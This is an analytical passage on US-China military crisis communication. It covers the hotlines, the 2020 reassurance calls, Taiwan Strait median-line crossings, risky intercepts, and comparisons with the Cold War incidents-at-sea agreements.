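The sources disagree about attempts at contact after the April 2001 collision. International Crisis Group writes that neither side used the presidential link during the dispute, but Bush remembered trying to reach Jiang. Both accounts could be right if the White House tried other routes, or if International Crisis Group did not count attempts that never got through.

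In December 2016, a Chinese vessel seized an American underwater drone. The Americans radioed the ship to ask for it back. Freeman and McFarland report that the ship acknowledged the messages and then ignored them, and that neither side seems to have used the Defense Telephone Link. The two sides were in radio contact, so there was no technical failure. The crew probably could not return the drone without orders, and the link requires 48 hours' notice, so a call could not have produced those orders while the ships were still close together.

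### The scare of autumn 2020

The one clear success came when relations were bad. China had expelled American journalists in 2020, and the two governments had quarrelled over the pandemic and the closure of China's consulate in Houston. At the end of September, Cooper and Stokes wrote that China had recently fired anti-ship ballistic missiles into the South China Sea while American aircraft watched. Mark Esper, Trump's defence secretary, had responded that the United States "won't cede an inch". The *South China Morning Post* reported that Beijing had told its officers not to fire the first shot in a crisis with the Americans.

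In the autumn of 2020, Beijing misread a series of American actions as possible preparation for an attack on Chinese outposts in the Spratlys, a group of disputed islands in the South China Sea. The US presidential election was weeks away, and Beijing feared that Trump might start a confrontation to help himself win.

According to Freeman and McFarland, the American defence establishment learned of this fear partly through Track 2 contacts, which are unofficial talks between people such as scholars and retired officers from both countries. Several American officials, including Milley and Chad Sbragia, then called their Chinese counterparts over the Defense Telephone Link and told them that China's analysis was wrong and that no attack was coming. Sbragia, the Pentagon's senior official for China, had helped negotiate the link years earlier as a Marine attaché in Beijing.

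Sbragia later told International Crisis Group that Chinese officials had called the information extremely important. He made some of the calls himself, so his account is not independent, but Beijing did take them, unlike in 2023, when it refused. The published accounts do not show how close Chinese commanders were to acting on the rumour, or whether the leadership believed the denial before the election passed without an attack, so it is hard to know what the calls prevented.

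These calls were also easy to take. Nobody had died or crossed a border, so neither side had an apology to demand. The Americans were offering reassurance, and the Chinese officials only had to listen. But the Americans made the calls, and only after learning from others that Beijing was worried. None of the accounts describes a Chinese official calling Washington to ask whether an attack was planned, an obvious use for a hotline.

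### Can Beijing answer quickly?

Many Americans who have dealt with China's silences blame its system of government, in which officials wait, sometimes for days, until the leadership decides on a response. Freeman and McFarland say officials wait because the system was built to pass instructions down rather than information up, and because lower officials who talk to a foreign government on their own initiative risk being accused of foreign influence.

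According to International Crisis Group, Chinese officials have nothing to tell the Americans until the leadership has chosen its position, so any earlier exchange will be one-way. They may also think that whoever calls first is accepting blame, and so wait for the side they hold responsible to call. In 2001 China issued its first statement on the collision at about the time Prueher got his first meeting, so the leadership had probably chosen its position before it let any official meet him.

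Evan Medeiros, who ran Asia policy at the National Security Council under Obama, blamed China's delays in answering on its collective decision-making, while International Crisis Group blames growing centralisation. If the need for consensus caused the delays, Xi's concentration of power should have shortened them, but the silences of 2022 and 2023 give no sign that it did. Delays caused by centralisation should have grown since the 1990s, but there are too few cases to tell whether they have.

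The events of 2020 are consistent with the explanation that China's system is slow to respond. Officials in Beijing had been discussing the supposed attack for some time, so the leadership could have authorised people to listen before the Americans called. But the events do rule out the stronger claim that the system cannot take an urgent call at all.

Slow bureaucracy explains other cases much less well. Chinese leaders had weeks to prepare for Pelosi's visit in August 2022 and had already planned their military response, so indecision does not explain why Austin and Milley could not get through. There was also no emergency in November 2024, when Dong declined to meet Austin. Robertson (2024) reported in *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* that the talks had not broken down in this way for a year. Dong had given an answer by declining, so a slow bureaucracy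 is not needed to explain what happened.

Chinese officials also make the first call when they want to. The PLA used the Defense Telephone Link to request a conversation with the head of the US Navy after American operations in the South China Sea, and Beijing proposed the 2021 call between Wei and Austin. Both requests presumably had approval from above. The risk of censure seems to fall on officials who act without permission, and the leadership can remove that risk by approving a call.

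The slow system therefore explains perhaps the first day or two of silence after a surprise such as the 2001 collision. Longer silences, and those that follow weeks of warning, require a decision not to respond, and many strategists think Beijing withholds contact on purpose. On the first day, Washington cannot tell whether a silence is deliberate or just slowness.

Kurt Campbell, then President Biden's coordinator for Asia policy, complained in 2021 that earlier hotlines had rung "kind of endlessly in empty rooms". Chinese experts interviewed by International Crisis Group that year said that past behaviour was no guide, and that Beijing would pick up the phone in a "real crisis". The calls of 2020 give this some support, since that was the only time in the table when Chinese leaders seem to have feared an imminent American attack. But if Beijing answers only when it is frightened, it would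 not answer in a crisis that alarmed only Washington, and American commanders would have to guess why.

### Would a text line help?

Christian Ruhl, a specialist in global risks, has proposed a text-only hotline, an idea that Freeman and McFarland support. Text lines are easier to protect against damage in a war, and they give the recipient time to read a message carefully and consult others. Partly for this reason, the original line between Washington and Moscow was a teletype, a machine that printed out messages. Cooper and Stokes note that it also spared the leaders from relying on an interpreter in real time. Ruhl's proposal includes a way to acknowledge a message without formally replying, so that a junior official could confirm receipt without committing the government to anything.

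A hotline on which duty officers could acknowledge messages would be most useful after a surprise. On the morning of the 2001 collision, a Chinese duty officer could have acknowledged an American message within minutes without taking a position on who had hit whom. Ambassador Prueher would still not have known whether the crew were safe, but he would have known that someone in Beijing had his questions. The line would also have suited the messages of 2020, when getting a reassurance to Beijing mattered more than getting a reply.

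The button would have done little in the other cases. Austin knew that Beijing had received his request in 2023 because Beijing refused it. The drone seizure was close to a test of the idea, since the Chinese ship acknowledged the American messages, but this did not help get the drone returned. Cooper and Stokes also report a worry that Beijing might answer a call only to stall. An automatic or junior-level receipt would make that easier. The button would protect the person pressing it only if China's leaders had decided in advance that officials could use it, so even this modest remedy depends on a political decision.

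International Crisis Group suggests halving the waiting times on the Defense Telephone Link, to 24 hours' notice for a call and 12 hours for a response. This would help when concern builds over several days, as in 2020. But Prueher, who had no defence hotline, got his meeting after about 12 hours. Americans still complain about that delay, and even the shortened timetable would be slower. International Crisis Group expects little from any hotline once a crisis has begun.

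Freeman and McFarland put more weight on contacts that neither side would bother to cancel. They point to the 1950s, when the Eisenhower administration threatened China with nuclear weapons, eight times by some counts, but also agreed to regular talks. The talks may have been little more than shouting matches, but they continued quietly until Henry Kissinger went to China in 1971, even though the two governments did not recognise each other. Freeman and McFarland also want a non-partisan coordinator attached to the National Security Council who would stay in post when administrations change.

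They also argue for unofficial contacts and regret the decline of the Wilson Center and the US Institute of Peace, which supported such exchanges. Both women worked at the institute before it closed, so they are not neutral, but the events of 2020 support their argument. A hotline is of limited use for reassuring the other side if the caller does not know what it fears, and in 2020 unofficial contacts supplied that knowledge.

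### The channels in late 2026

*Austin speaks with Chinese counterpart in latest reopening of talks* (Robertson, 2024) describes Austin's video call with Dong in April 2024 as one of many conversations American officials held to try to repair relations. Two months later Campbell, by then deputy secretary of state, was still warning that poor crisis communication could lead to "inadvertent escalation", The Japan Times reported. Dong refused to meet Austin that November. In the autumn of 2025 he met Hegseth, Austin's successor, who then announced new military channels. Freeman and McFarland call that announcement a ritual.

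Contact became more regular in 2026. Delegations held maritime safety talks in Hawaii on 28 and 29 May, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). General Yang Zhibin, commander of the PLA's Eastern Theater, which covers Taiwan, later led a delegation to a conference of defence chiefs in Canada, where it met American representatives. Shortly before Xi's state visit to the United States in September, the two sides were discussing better communication channels, according to sources cited in The Star's *China, US may unveil measures to boost military ties* (2026).

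During Xi's visit, the two sides promised to sign their crisis memorandum "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026). Xinhua's *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) covers the wider package, from tariffs to Iran.

The crisis working group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Cynthia Carras, the Pentagon's principal director for China, Taiwan and Mongolia, led the American side. Her counterpart was Senior Colonel Wang Wei of the Office for International Military Cooperation, which handles requests for calls. The American account, Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), describes the meeting as annual, though it was only the group's fourth in six years. It says the officials discussed "additional channels" for managing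 crises and ways to communicate quickly.

China's defence ministry gave a more general account of the same meeting. Its spokesman, Chen Xi, said the two sides had discussed carrying out the presidents' consensus, strengthening communication and avoiding miscalculation, but he did not mention new channels. When a reporter asked about rumoured visits to China by Hegseth and the American commander in the Pacific, Chen neither confirmed nor denied them. He said the two defence establishments were coordinating on dialogues at different levels, according to Xinhua.

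Negotiators had hoped to finish the memorandum before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to Церковный. This time the delay was at least partly due to disagreements inside the US administration. The maritime safety talks in Shanghai went ahead from 18 to 20 November, and the two militaries settled the topics for their next working meeting in 2027.

The Shenzhen meeting ended with an agreement to draw up an action plan for relations. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) does not mention a signed memorandum. At a three-way summit with Trump and the Russian leader the same day, Xi called for crisis communication and prevention mechanisms, which suggests he saw the subject as unfinished. By early December neither Washington nor Beijing had announced a signing. Their public statements about the memorandum do not mention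 the 48-hour notice or who would have to answer a call.

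## What counts of flights and intercepts show

American and Chinese defence chiefs speak a handful of times in most years, but Chinese military aircraft flew near Taiwan on 29 of the 30 days of November 2026. Because flights are so frequent, counts kept over several years can show roughly when an unwritten limit broke down and whether it recovered. The counts are most useful for the median line in the Taiwan Strait and for the distance that Chinese fighters keep from American aircraft off China's coast.

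### The median line

The Department of War's yearly report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), dates the median line in the Taiwan Strait to the late 1950s and states that China honoured it until 2019. Most accounts credit the line to Benjamin Davis, an American general who commanded air units on Taiwan in the 1950s. Washington had a defence treaty with Taipei and did not want a dogfight to drag it into a war. Neither Beijing nor Taipei signed an agreement to observe the line.

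Chinese flights crossed the line in 1999, so it held less perfectly than the Pentagon's wording suggests. At a 2024 event, transcribed in CSIS's *A Discussion on the Defense Department's 2024 China Military Power Report* (2024), Michael Chase, then the Pentagon's senior official for China, said the older crossings were rare and that the Pentagon interpreted them as reserved for political signals. Crossing the middle of the Strait could send Taipei such a signal only if pilots were expected to follow the rule and turn back.

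In March 2019 two Chinese fighters deliberately crossed the median line of the Taiwan Strait. More crossed in August and September 2020, during visits to Taipei by the American health secretary and an under secretary of state. On 21 September 2020 a spokesman for China's foreign ministry said that Taiwan was part of China and that the Strait had no median line. By 7 October Taiwan had counted 49 crossings that year, the most in any year since 1990 according to its defence minister (Focus Taiwan, *Chinese warplanes make most median line crossings in 30 years*, 2020).

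The spokesman's denial that the median line existed probably mattered more than the flights. Both sides could still treat the line as a limit after an occasional crossing, but Taipei had little reason to expect Beijing to respect it after the denial. Crossings became routine after Pelosi's visit in August 2022.

### Adding up the crossings

Taiwan's defence ministry has published daily reports of Chinese flights since September 2020. Totals compiled from these reports cover different things. Some cover crossings of the median line, and others cover entries into Taiwan's air defence identification zone, a much larger area, mostly international airspace, in which Taipei asks aircraft to identify themselves. The widest totals cover every Chinese military aircraft that the ministry detects near the island. A dash in the table means there is no comparable figure.

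| Year | Median line | Entries into the air defence zone | All aircraft near Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 49 aircraft by 7 October | 380 | – |
| 2021 | 240 days | 960 or 972 | – |
| 2022 | 269 days | 1,738 | – |
| 2023 | 271 days | 1,703 | 4,734 |
| 2024 | 313 days | About 3,075, or 3,615 | 5,107 |
| 2025 | – | 3,764 | 5,709 |
| 2026 | 137 aircraft in November | 202 in November | 2,558 to the end of November |

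The figures for days come from the Jamestown Foundation's *Military Implications of PLA Aircraft Incursions in Taiwan's Airspace 2024*. The 240 days for 2021 look too high, since most Chinese flights that year went into the south-western corner of the zone rather than across the middle of the Strait. One possible reason is that Taiwan's Ministry of National Defense also counts aircraft that cross the median line's extension beyond the Strait. Its *Defense News 114.06.26* (2025) lists 16 of 21 aircraft as having crossed the line "and its extension".

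A change of definition probably also explains the most alarming jump in the table. The Taipei Times (2026) printed a yearly series from Taiwan's ruling party in which Chinese sorties rose from 1,738 in 2022 to 4,734 in 2023. But entries into the zone fell slightly that year, according to *China's military coercion of Taiwan*, from the Australian think tank ASPI. The party seems to have switched from counting entries to counting every aircraft near the island.

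Careful counts also differ. ASPI gives 3,615 entries into the zone for 2024, while *Tracking China's Increased Military Activities in the Indo-Pacific in 2025* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026) reports a rise of 22.4 per cent to 3,764 in 2025, which implies about 3,075 in 2024. For one day of exercises in October 2024, the Pentagon reports that 111 aircraft crossed the median line, while Lin and colleagues report the same 111 as entries into the zone.

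The change in scale matters more than these discrepancies. Taiwan counted 49 crossings in more than nine months of 2020 and 137 in November 2026 alone, when 294 Chinese aircraft flew near the island, according to Connell (2026) in *Strait Snapshot, November 2026 Update*.

That total was the highest of 2026 but 27 per cent below the figure for November 2025. The monthly average for 2026 so far is about half that of 2025. Zhang (2026), in *Why PLA jet sorties near Taiwan dropped to a 3-year low*, reported in July that Beijing was sending fewer aircraft and more coastguard patrols. Chinese warships near Taiwan averaged 7.67 a day in November, the highest monthly average of the year.

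Chinese aircraft still cross the median line even though flights have dropped. Almost half of November's flights crossed it, and in July a Chinese military helicopter crossed it, apparently for the first time, according to Focus Taiwan's *In apparent 1st, PLA chopper crosses Taiwan Strait median line* (2026). A high daily count does not necessarily mean crossings, however. On 2 November Taiwan counted 49 aircraft, the most on any day in 2026, but reported none crossing the line.

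### Why the line held and then failed

Two of the five conditions for a tacit rule have hardly changed since the 1950s. The line was as obvious as ever, and radars on both coasts could detect a crossing. Since 2020, Taiwan has also reported each crossing publicly.

For decades Taiwan flew American fighters that could threaten the mainland coast, so the median line in the Taiwan Strait protected Fujian as well as Taiwan. As the PLA grew stronger, Beijing had less to fear from Taiwanese flights, and the line came to restrict mainly China's own pilots.

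Taiwan responded to crossings by sending fighters to meet the Chinese aircraft, because flying towards Fujian in return would have given a much stronger opponent a reason to shoot. Each crossing cost Taiwan more than it cost China. By October 2020 Taiwan's air force and navy had flown nearly 3,000 sorties in response and spent more than NT$30 billion (about US$1 billion), or 8.7 per cent of the defence ministry's budget, according to FPRI's *Breaking the Barrier* (2024). In March 2021 the ministry decided to track some Chinese flights from the ground instead of sending fighters to meet every one.

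The United States could not respond in kind on Taiwan's behalf by sailing through the Strait, because its warships had never kept to the median line. Its passages also became less frequent each year. SCSPI's *An Incomplete Report on US Military Activities in the South China Sea* (2026), from a Beijing think tank that tracks foreign forces near China, lists 12 American passages in 2021, nine in 2022, six in 2023, five in 2024 and three in 2025.

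Taipei also had no good way to ask what a crossing meant, because Beijing had cut official contact in 2016, after Tsai Ing-wen became president. This was probably a lesser cause, since Beijing had made its meaning clear enough by September 2020 and talking would not have given Taiwan more leverage.

But the military balance had been shifting since the 1990s, so it cannot explain why Beijing stopped observing the line in 2019 and 2020 rather than ten years earlier. Beijing itself gives a political explanation.

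### Who changed first

In Beijing's account, Taipei and Washington changed their conduct first. Tsai would not endorse the formula, accepted by her predecessor, that Taiwan and the mainland belong to one China. The United States approved a large sale of F-16 fighters in 2019 and sent more senior officials to Taipei in 2020. According to ASPI, Chinese bombers began flying around the island in 2016, the year Tsai took office. If the median line was part of a wider understanding about Taiwan's status, Beijing could argue that it stopped observing the line only after Taipei and Washington had broken other parts of that understanding.

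The counts partly support this, because Chinese activity does follow events in Taipei and Washington. The PLA held large exercises after two speeches by Tsai's successor, Lai Ching-te, in 2024. In October 2025 Lai left out his usual statement that the two sides are "not subordinate to each other", and no exercise followed. Two months later Washington approved a record $11.1 billion in arms sales to Taiwan, and the PLA began another exercise on 29 December.

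Taiwan's air force had kept to its own side of the Taiwan Strait's median line, which limited military flights, so Beijing was responding to diplomacy and arms sales by breaking a military rule. If the flights were punishment, they should also have eased once the offence was over. Lin and colleagues found that monthly entries into Taiwan's air defence identification zone fell to 64 in January 2024 but never dropped below 209 between Lai's inauguration that May and the end of 2025. Pentagon officials conclude that Beijing now wants to force Taipei into unification talks as well as deter independence.

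The figures for 2026 weaken the argument that Chinese pressure always increases. Entries into the zone fell to 159 in October, according to *Strait Snapshot, October 2026 Update* (Connell, 2026), in a year when Trump and Xi were meeting and negotiating. Taiwan counted an average of four aircraft a day during the week of the November summit in Shenzhen, and none on 28 November, when it held local elections. The low of January 2024 also came in the month of Taiwan's presidential election. Weather can explain a day without flights, but Beijing also has reason to be careful around elections, if Bush is right about the lesson it drew from 1996.

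Both accounts of the line's failure can be partly true. Beijing had a political grievance, which helps to explain when the crossings began. By 2019 it could act on that grievance at little risk, which explains why the crossings continued in quiet months.

The PLA has since begun to test lines closer to the island. In its December 2025 exercise, several of the zones it announced reached well inside Taiwan's territorial waters. Taiwan reported that 27 rockets landed north of Keelung, and by some reports the PLA fired into waters 12 to 24 nautical miles from the coast, just outside the territorial limit. That limit is at least as obvious as the median line, and international law supports it, although Beijing regards the waters as its own.

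### Ten feet apart

The median line was a rule between Beijing and Taipei, though an American drew it. For American and Chinese forces, the closest equivalent is the distance between a Chinese fighter and the American plane it intercepts. The Department of Defense's *2023 CMPR Fact Sheet*, a summary of that year's report on the Chinese military, counts over 180 "coercive and risky" intercepts of American aircraft between the autumn of 2021 and the autumn of 2023. That was more than in the previous decade, according to the U.S. Air Force's *U.S. Focuses on Deterrence as China Raises Stakes in Indo-Pacific*. The South China Morning Post's *China's military involved in over 180 'coercive and risky' incidents against US* reports a total of nearly 300 when cases involving allies and partners are included.

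Ely Ratner, then the Pentagon's top official for the region, said in remarks carried by the U.S. Air Force that the American count included reckless manoeuvres, approaches that were too fast or too close, and the release of flares or chaff (metallic strips that confuse radar). It excluded ordinary escorts at a safe distance.

A Chinese fighter over the East China Sea sped towards an American aircraft and crossed beneath its nose, so the crew lost sight of it. The American pilot moved away, and the fighter returned to within 10 to 15 feet, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Over the South China Sea, another fighter came within 40 feet of an American plane, flew repeatedly above and below it and showed its weapons. When the Americans radioed, the Chinese pilot swore at them, Flying magazine reported. Wang Wei had come closer, to about five feet, before the 2001 collision.

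Ships come close as well. On 3 June 2023 a Chinese destroyer cut across the bow of an American one in the Taiwan Strait, passing about 150 yards away by the American account. ASPI's *China's air and maritime coercion* includes the incident. It relies on the Pentagon for American cases and notes that the Pentagon gave details of 15 incidents, so outsiders can examine about one in twelve of the intercepts behind the headline figure.

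The Pentagon's count has other limits. Its officers decide which intercepts are risky, and they published the videos in October 2023, when Washington was trying to change Beijing's behaviour. They did not publish the number of safe intercepts, so the count doesn't show whether Chinese pilots became more reckless or just intercepted American planes more often.

### American flights by the Chinese count

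Beijing prefers to count American flights rather than Chinese intercepts. Yeo (2023), in *China's defense minister defends country's response to 'provocation'*, reported that Li Shangfu asked at the Singapore conference in June 2023 why foreign aircraft and warships were operating so close to China, and told their governments to mind their own business. On this view, China would not need to intercept the Americans if they stayed away.

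SCSPI estimated that the US made about 1,200 reconnaissance flights over the South China Sea in 2025, up from about 1,000 in 2024, and attributed the increase mainly to drones and to bases in the Philippines. Global Times (2025), a Chinese state newspaper, reported that the 2024 figure was not significantly higher than that of 2022. The recent totals are far above the 200 a year that a Chinese official gave for the late 1990s. These figures come from different sources and cover different areas, but a large increase over 25 years is hard to doubt.

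SCSPI uses public data and says its statistics are incomplete, so it will miss aircraft it cannot trace. Its figure covers only one sea and one kind of mission. China's state broadcaster, CGTN (2026), reported a much larger number from the same think tank, more than 20,000 sorties in 2025. That number covers the whole Western Pacific and every country from outside the region, and it includes fighters and helicopters, so it is not a count of spy flights near China.

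| Counter | What it includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's defence ministry | Chinese military aircraft it detects near the island | Flights it does not detect, and its own flights |
| Jamestown Foundation | Days with reported crossings | How many aircraft crossed |
| Pentagon | Intercepts that American officials judge risky | Safe intercepts, and how near China the American plane was |
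| SCSPI | American reconnaissance flights it can trace over the South China Sea | Untraceable flights, other seas, and Chinese intercepts |
| ASPI, Connell, Lin and colleagues | Mainly totals built from official reports | Anything the officials did not publish |

Even the independent tallies therefore rest largely on figures from one of the parties, but figures from opposing sides can be combined. Going by SCSPI's numbers, the United States appears to have flown roughly 2,000 reconnaissance flights over the South China Sea during the two years in which the Pentagon recorded its 180 risky intercepts. Some of those intercepts took place elsewhere or involved other kinds of aircraft, so probably fewer than one reconnaissance flight in ten met a dangerous response. Chinese pilots usually either stayed away or flew in a way the Americans could accept.

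The timing of American flights gives Beijing's argument some support. The Star's *US spy planes boost South China Sea sorties, Chinese group says* (2021) reported a record 94 American flights in November 2021, 25 per cent above the previous monthly record, just as the Pentagon's two-year period was beginning. The increase may have provoked more intercepts. But the yearly number of flights then stayed roughly level until 2024, while the number of risky intercepts changed.

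### An order or a rule

According to a Department of War summary, the PLA made fewer risky intercepts of American aircraft after late 2023 than in the previous two years. In December 2024 Ratner called this a "substantial decline". Neither gave a number, and Nghiên cứu Biển Đông's *2024 Report on Military and Security Developments Involving China*, a Vietnamese commentary, criticizes the claim for lacking detailed context. Without a later count to compare with the 180, the size of the decline is unknown.

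Ratner attributed the decline to the publicity that the Pentagon gave to the intercepts and to "very senior level diplomacy". Both would have influenced China's leaders first, and the pilots through them. The dates fit this explanation. The decline began around the time of the Woodside summit, before the maritime safety talks resumed in April 2024 with unsafe encounters on the agenda (Baldor, 2024, *US-Chinese military talks resume on safety in the air and at sea*).

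The improvement was also selective, as Chinese forces continued to make unsafe manoeuvres near the forces of America's allies. In 2024, for instance, Chinese fighters released flares at a Philippine fisheries patrol plane and came within 15 metres of it. In December 2025 fighters from a Chinese aircraft carrier locked their radars on Japanese jets, which a pilot may take as preparation to fire. This pattern fits an order to avoid trouble with Washington better than a rule about safe distances, which would also protect Filipino and Japanese crews.

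American conduct may have changed too. In its report for 2024, SCSPI said the United States had become more aware of risk and had flown fewer "provocative" reconnaissance missions close to China. If that is correct, both sides eased off at the same time, which is how a tacit rule might begin. But neither government has described these changes as an exchange, and SCSPI gives no figure for the drop in American missions.

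Falls in American flights are ambiguous in the same way. RANE's *U.S. Reconnaissance Flights in the South China Sea Drop 30% in February* (2026), citing Chinese press figures, reports 72 flights that month, down from 102 in January. Washington may have wanted to avoid friction before Trump's planned meeting with Xi in April. A shortage of planes is at least as likely an explanation, because Washington had moved aircraft to the Middle East, and flights had also dipped during the brief conflict with Iran in June 2025.

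An order is easier to reverse than a rule, because the office that gave it can withdraw it without telling the other side. American crews received no warning when Chinese intercepts became more aggressive before the 2001 collision. The best way to distinguish an order from a rule is to see how pilots behave when relations worsen. Late 2024 provides a little evidence. Beijing declined a meeting between defence chiefs and ignored a call request from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, but Ratner was still reporting fewer risky intercepts that December, so pilots' restraint continued despite worse relations between the ministries. The spring of 2025, when each country raised tariffs on the other above 100 per cent, would be a harder test, but the public record contains no count of risky intercepts for those months.

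## The agreements compared with those of the Cold War

When a government signs rules for how its pilots should fly, the other side can cite them against it, which it cannot do with an internal order. Washington and Moscow signed two main agreements on encounters between their forces, INCSEA in 1972 and the Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities in 1989. Washington and Beijing have signed three, the MMCA in 1998 and two memoranda in 2014. INCSEA set rules for captains and required a yearly meeting to review them. The United States and China agreed on meetings first and wrote the rules 16 years later.

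### Rules for captains and aircrew

In the 1960s American and Soviet ships shouldered each other aside, and aircraft of both sides made mock attacks. Soviet warships collided with the American destroyer *Walker* in the Sea of Japan. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea while making close passes at the carrier *Essex*, killing its whole crew. Washington proposed talks that year, but Moscow did not accept until November 1970. The naval staffs then needed only two nine-day sessions, which they kept away from political attention, according to Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. The navy secretary, John Warner, and the Soviet admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the Incidents at Sea agreement during the Moscow summit of May 1972.

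Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, describes INCSEA article by article. Ships must stay well clear of each other and not disrupt each other's formations. A ship watching another must keep far enough away to avoid a collision. Ships may not simulate attacks, launch objects towards a passing ship or light up its bridge. Aircraft commanders must be cautious in approaching the other side's aircraft and ships, and may not simulate attacks on them or perform aerobatics over ships. A summary by the Federation of American Scientists adds that each side normally gives three to five days' notice of anything that might endanger ships or aircraft. A 1973 protocol extended the ban on mock attacks to civilian ships.

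These rules assume that the two navies will spy on each other. They set no minimum distance. The Soviets asked for one, and the Americans refused.

During the first year the two navies drew up special signals for their ships, including one that meant "I am towing survey equipment". Such signals prevent misunderstandings, but they do not stop a captain from interfering on purpose. In March 2009 two Chinese cargo ships tried to snag the cable that the *Impeccable*, an American surveillance ship, was towing south of Hainan. The signal would have done little to protect the cable, because the ships were deliberately targeting it.

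The 1989 agreement covers ground forces as well as ships and aircraft. The text, in the United Nations' *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities* (1990), deals with four dangers: straying into the other side's territory, using lasers that could cause harm, hampering the other side's forces in a "special caution area" that both sides have designated, and interfering with its command networks. It binds the US Coast Guard and the Soviet border troops as well as the regular forces. Aircrews within sight of each other must listen on one of two named radio frequencies. If they have no common language, they use set phrases, and if the radio fails, they use visual signals.

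An annex deals with crews who enter the other side's territory in an emergency. The host must protect their equipment, help them repair it, and let them contact their defence attaché or consul as soon as possible. China and the United States had no such agreement in 2001, when the damaged EP-3 landed on Hainan. A similar annex would have answered most of the questions about access to the crew and the return of the plane, but it would not have settled who caused the collision.

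The agreement covers only unintentional acts, so Soviet and American officials said it was not aimed at incidents like the 1983 Soviet shootdown of a South Korean airliner, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pact on Accidental Clashes OKd*.

### An agreement to hold meetings

The MMCA contains no instructions for anyone at sea or in the air. In the *Agreement on Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety* (1998, full text in "The World and Japan" Database), the two defence ministries promise only to "encourage and facilitate, as appropriate" consultations between their delegations. The delegations, each led by an admiral or general, meet once a year for two or three days. Working groups study particular subjects, and the two sides can hold a special meeting if both agree. The agenda "may include" avoiding accidents at sea, among other topics. Either side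 can miss a meeting by giving written notice, or leave the agreement with three months' notice.

David Winkler, a naval historian who advised the American delegation, writes for the U.S. Naval Institute that the Americans did not want the words "incidents at sea" in the agreement's title because the phrase recalled the Cold War and Washington wanted a different relationship with China. The negotiators copied INCSEA's yearly meetings, alternating hosts and confidentiality, but left out its ship signals. Winkler calls that an oversight and blames neither delegation.

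Washington continued for years to refuse an INCSEA with China. In 2011 Admiral Gary Roughead, then head of the US Navy, said that the international collision rules were enough. Pedrozo, a former Navy lawyer who had worked on the MMCA negotiations, agreed. He argued that an INCSEA would flatter the Chinese navy by treating it as an equal, and that Beijing would use the talks to demand a minimum distance from its coast. He added that the agreement would not bind the fishing boats and civilian patrol ships that caused most of the trouble. His argument about status is less convincing now, but the one about civilian vessels still holds. In a 2020 memo for Brookings, a Washington think tank, Rush Doshi complained that the existing texts did not cover China's coastguard or its maritime militia.

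The two sides also had different aims for the meetings. Redden and Saunders (2012), in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, report that the Americans came to discuss how to keep ships and aircraft apart, while the Chinese came to discuss wider political and military complaints. The meetings were meant to be annual, but the one in April 2002 was only the third in four years, according to the Office of International Information Programs (2002).

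### The memoranda of 2014

In August 2014 a Chinese fighter intercepted an American P-8 patrol plane off Hainan in a way that Washington called dangerous. The National Interest's *MOUs* credits the incident with energising American officials before a summit in Beijing that November, where the two presidents announced both memoranda. Lincoln Daily News reported that Chinese negotiators raised the spy flights during the talks and that the Americans told them the flights would continue.

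The memorandum on safe conduct has an annex of rules for ships, which includes INCSEA's ban on simulating attacks by aiming guns, radars or torpedo tubes. It also adds the ship signals missing from the MMCA, using the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, a voluntary code that 21 Pacific navies had reaffirmed that April. Rules for aircraft followed in September 2015, in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Rules of Behavior for Safety of Air and Maritime Encounters (Supplement)* (2015). Redden and Saunders found that before then, no universally agreed written procedure covered military aircraft meeting in international airspace, and pilots relied on custom.

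The other memorandum is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding on Notification of Major Military Activities* (2014). Despite the title, neither of its 2014 annexes requires a warning before an exercise begins. The two sides may choose to brief each other on defence white papers and strategy documents, and to invite each other to observe exercises. Under a 2015 annex on crisis notification, they should review the circumstances of every proposed call on the Defense Telephone Link at a yearly meeting held alongside the defence policy talks. Beijing had suspended those talks by the time it refused Austin's call in February 2023.

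| Text | Main duties | Binding? | Signals | Who meets | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INCSEA, 1972 | Keep clear, approach with caution, no mock attacks | Yes, on both governments | International code and special ship signals | Navies, yearly | Reports through naval attachés, then the yearly review |
| Dangerous Military Activities, 1989 | Prevent four kinds of dangerous act | Yes, on both governments | Radio frequencies, phrases and visual signals | Joint Military Commission, at least yearly | Reports through defence attachés, then the commission |
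| MMCA, 1998 | Consult | Yes, on the defence ministries, but only to consult | None | Admirals or generals, yearly, and working groups | Special meeting if both agree |
| Notification memorandum, 2014 | Share policy documents, invite observers | No | None | Colonels or civilian equivalents, yearly | Consultation |
| Safe-conduct memorandum, 2014, with air annex, 2015 | Rules for ships and aircraft, no mock attacks by ships | No | Pacific navies' ship signals | MMCA delegations | Review at MMCA meetings |

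None of the five texts sets a penalty for violations. The US–Soviet agreements depended just as much as the US–China ones on each side wanting the other to keep behaving well.

### A fighter across the nose

If a Soviet fighter had cut close across the nose of an American patrol plane over the Barents Sea in 1990, both crews should already have been listening on the same frequency, and the American pilot would have had set phrases to use if the Russian spoke no English. INCSEA specified no minimum distance, so the two navies might have disagreed about whether the fighter came too close, but both accepted that its pilot had a duty of caution and that the American plane had a right to be there.

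US aircrews reported encounters after landing, and the US Navy could raise them with the Soviet naval attaché in Washington. Serious cases went into a file for the yearly review. The Navy stamped such papers "FOR US-USSR EYES ONLY". Peter Schoette, an American diplomat who attended two reviews in the mid-1980s, saw a Soviet admiral admit that one of his pilots had broken the agreement and promise to punish the pilot. The admission did the admiral little harm because the meeting was private.

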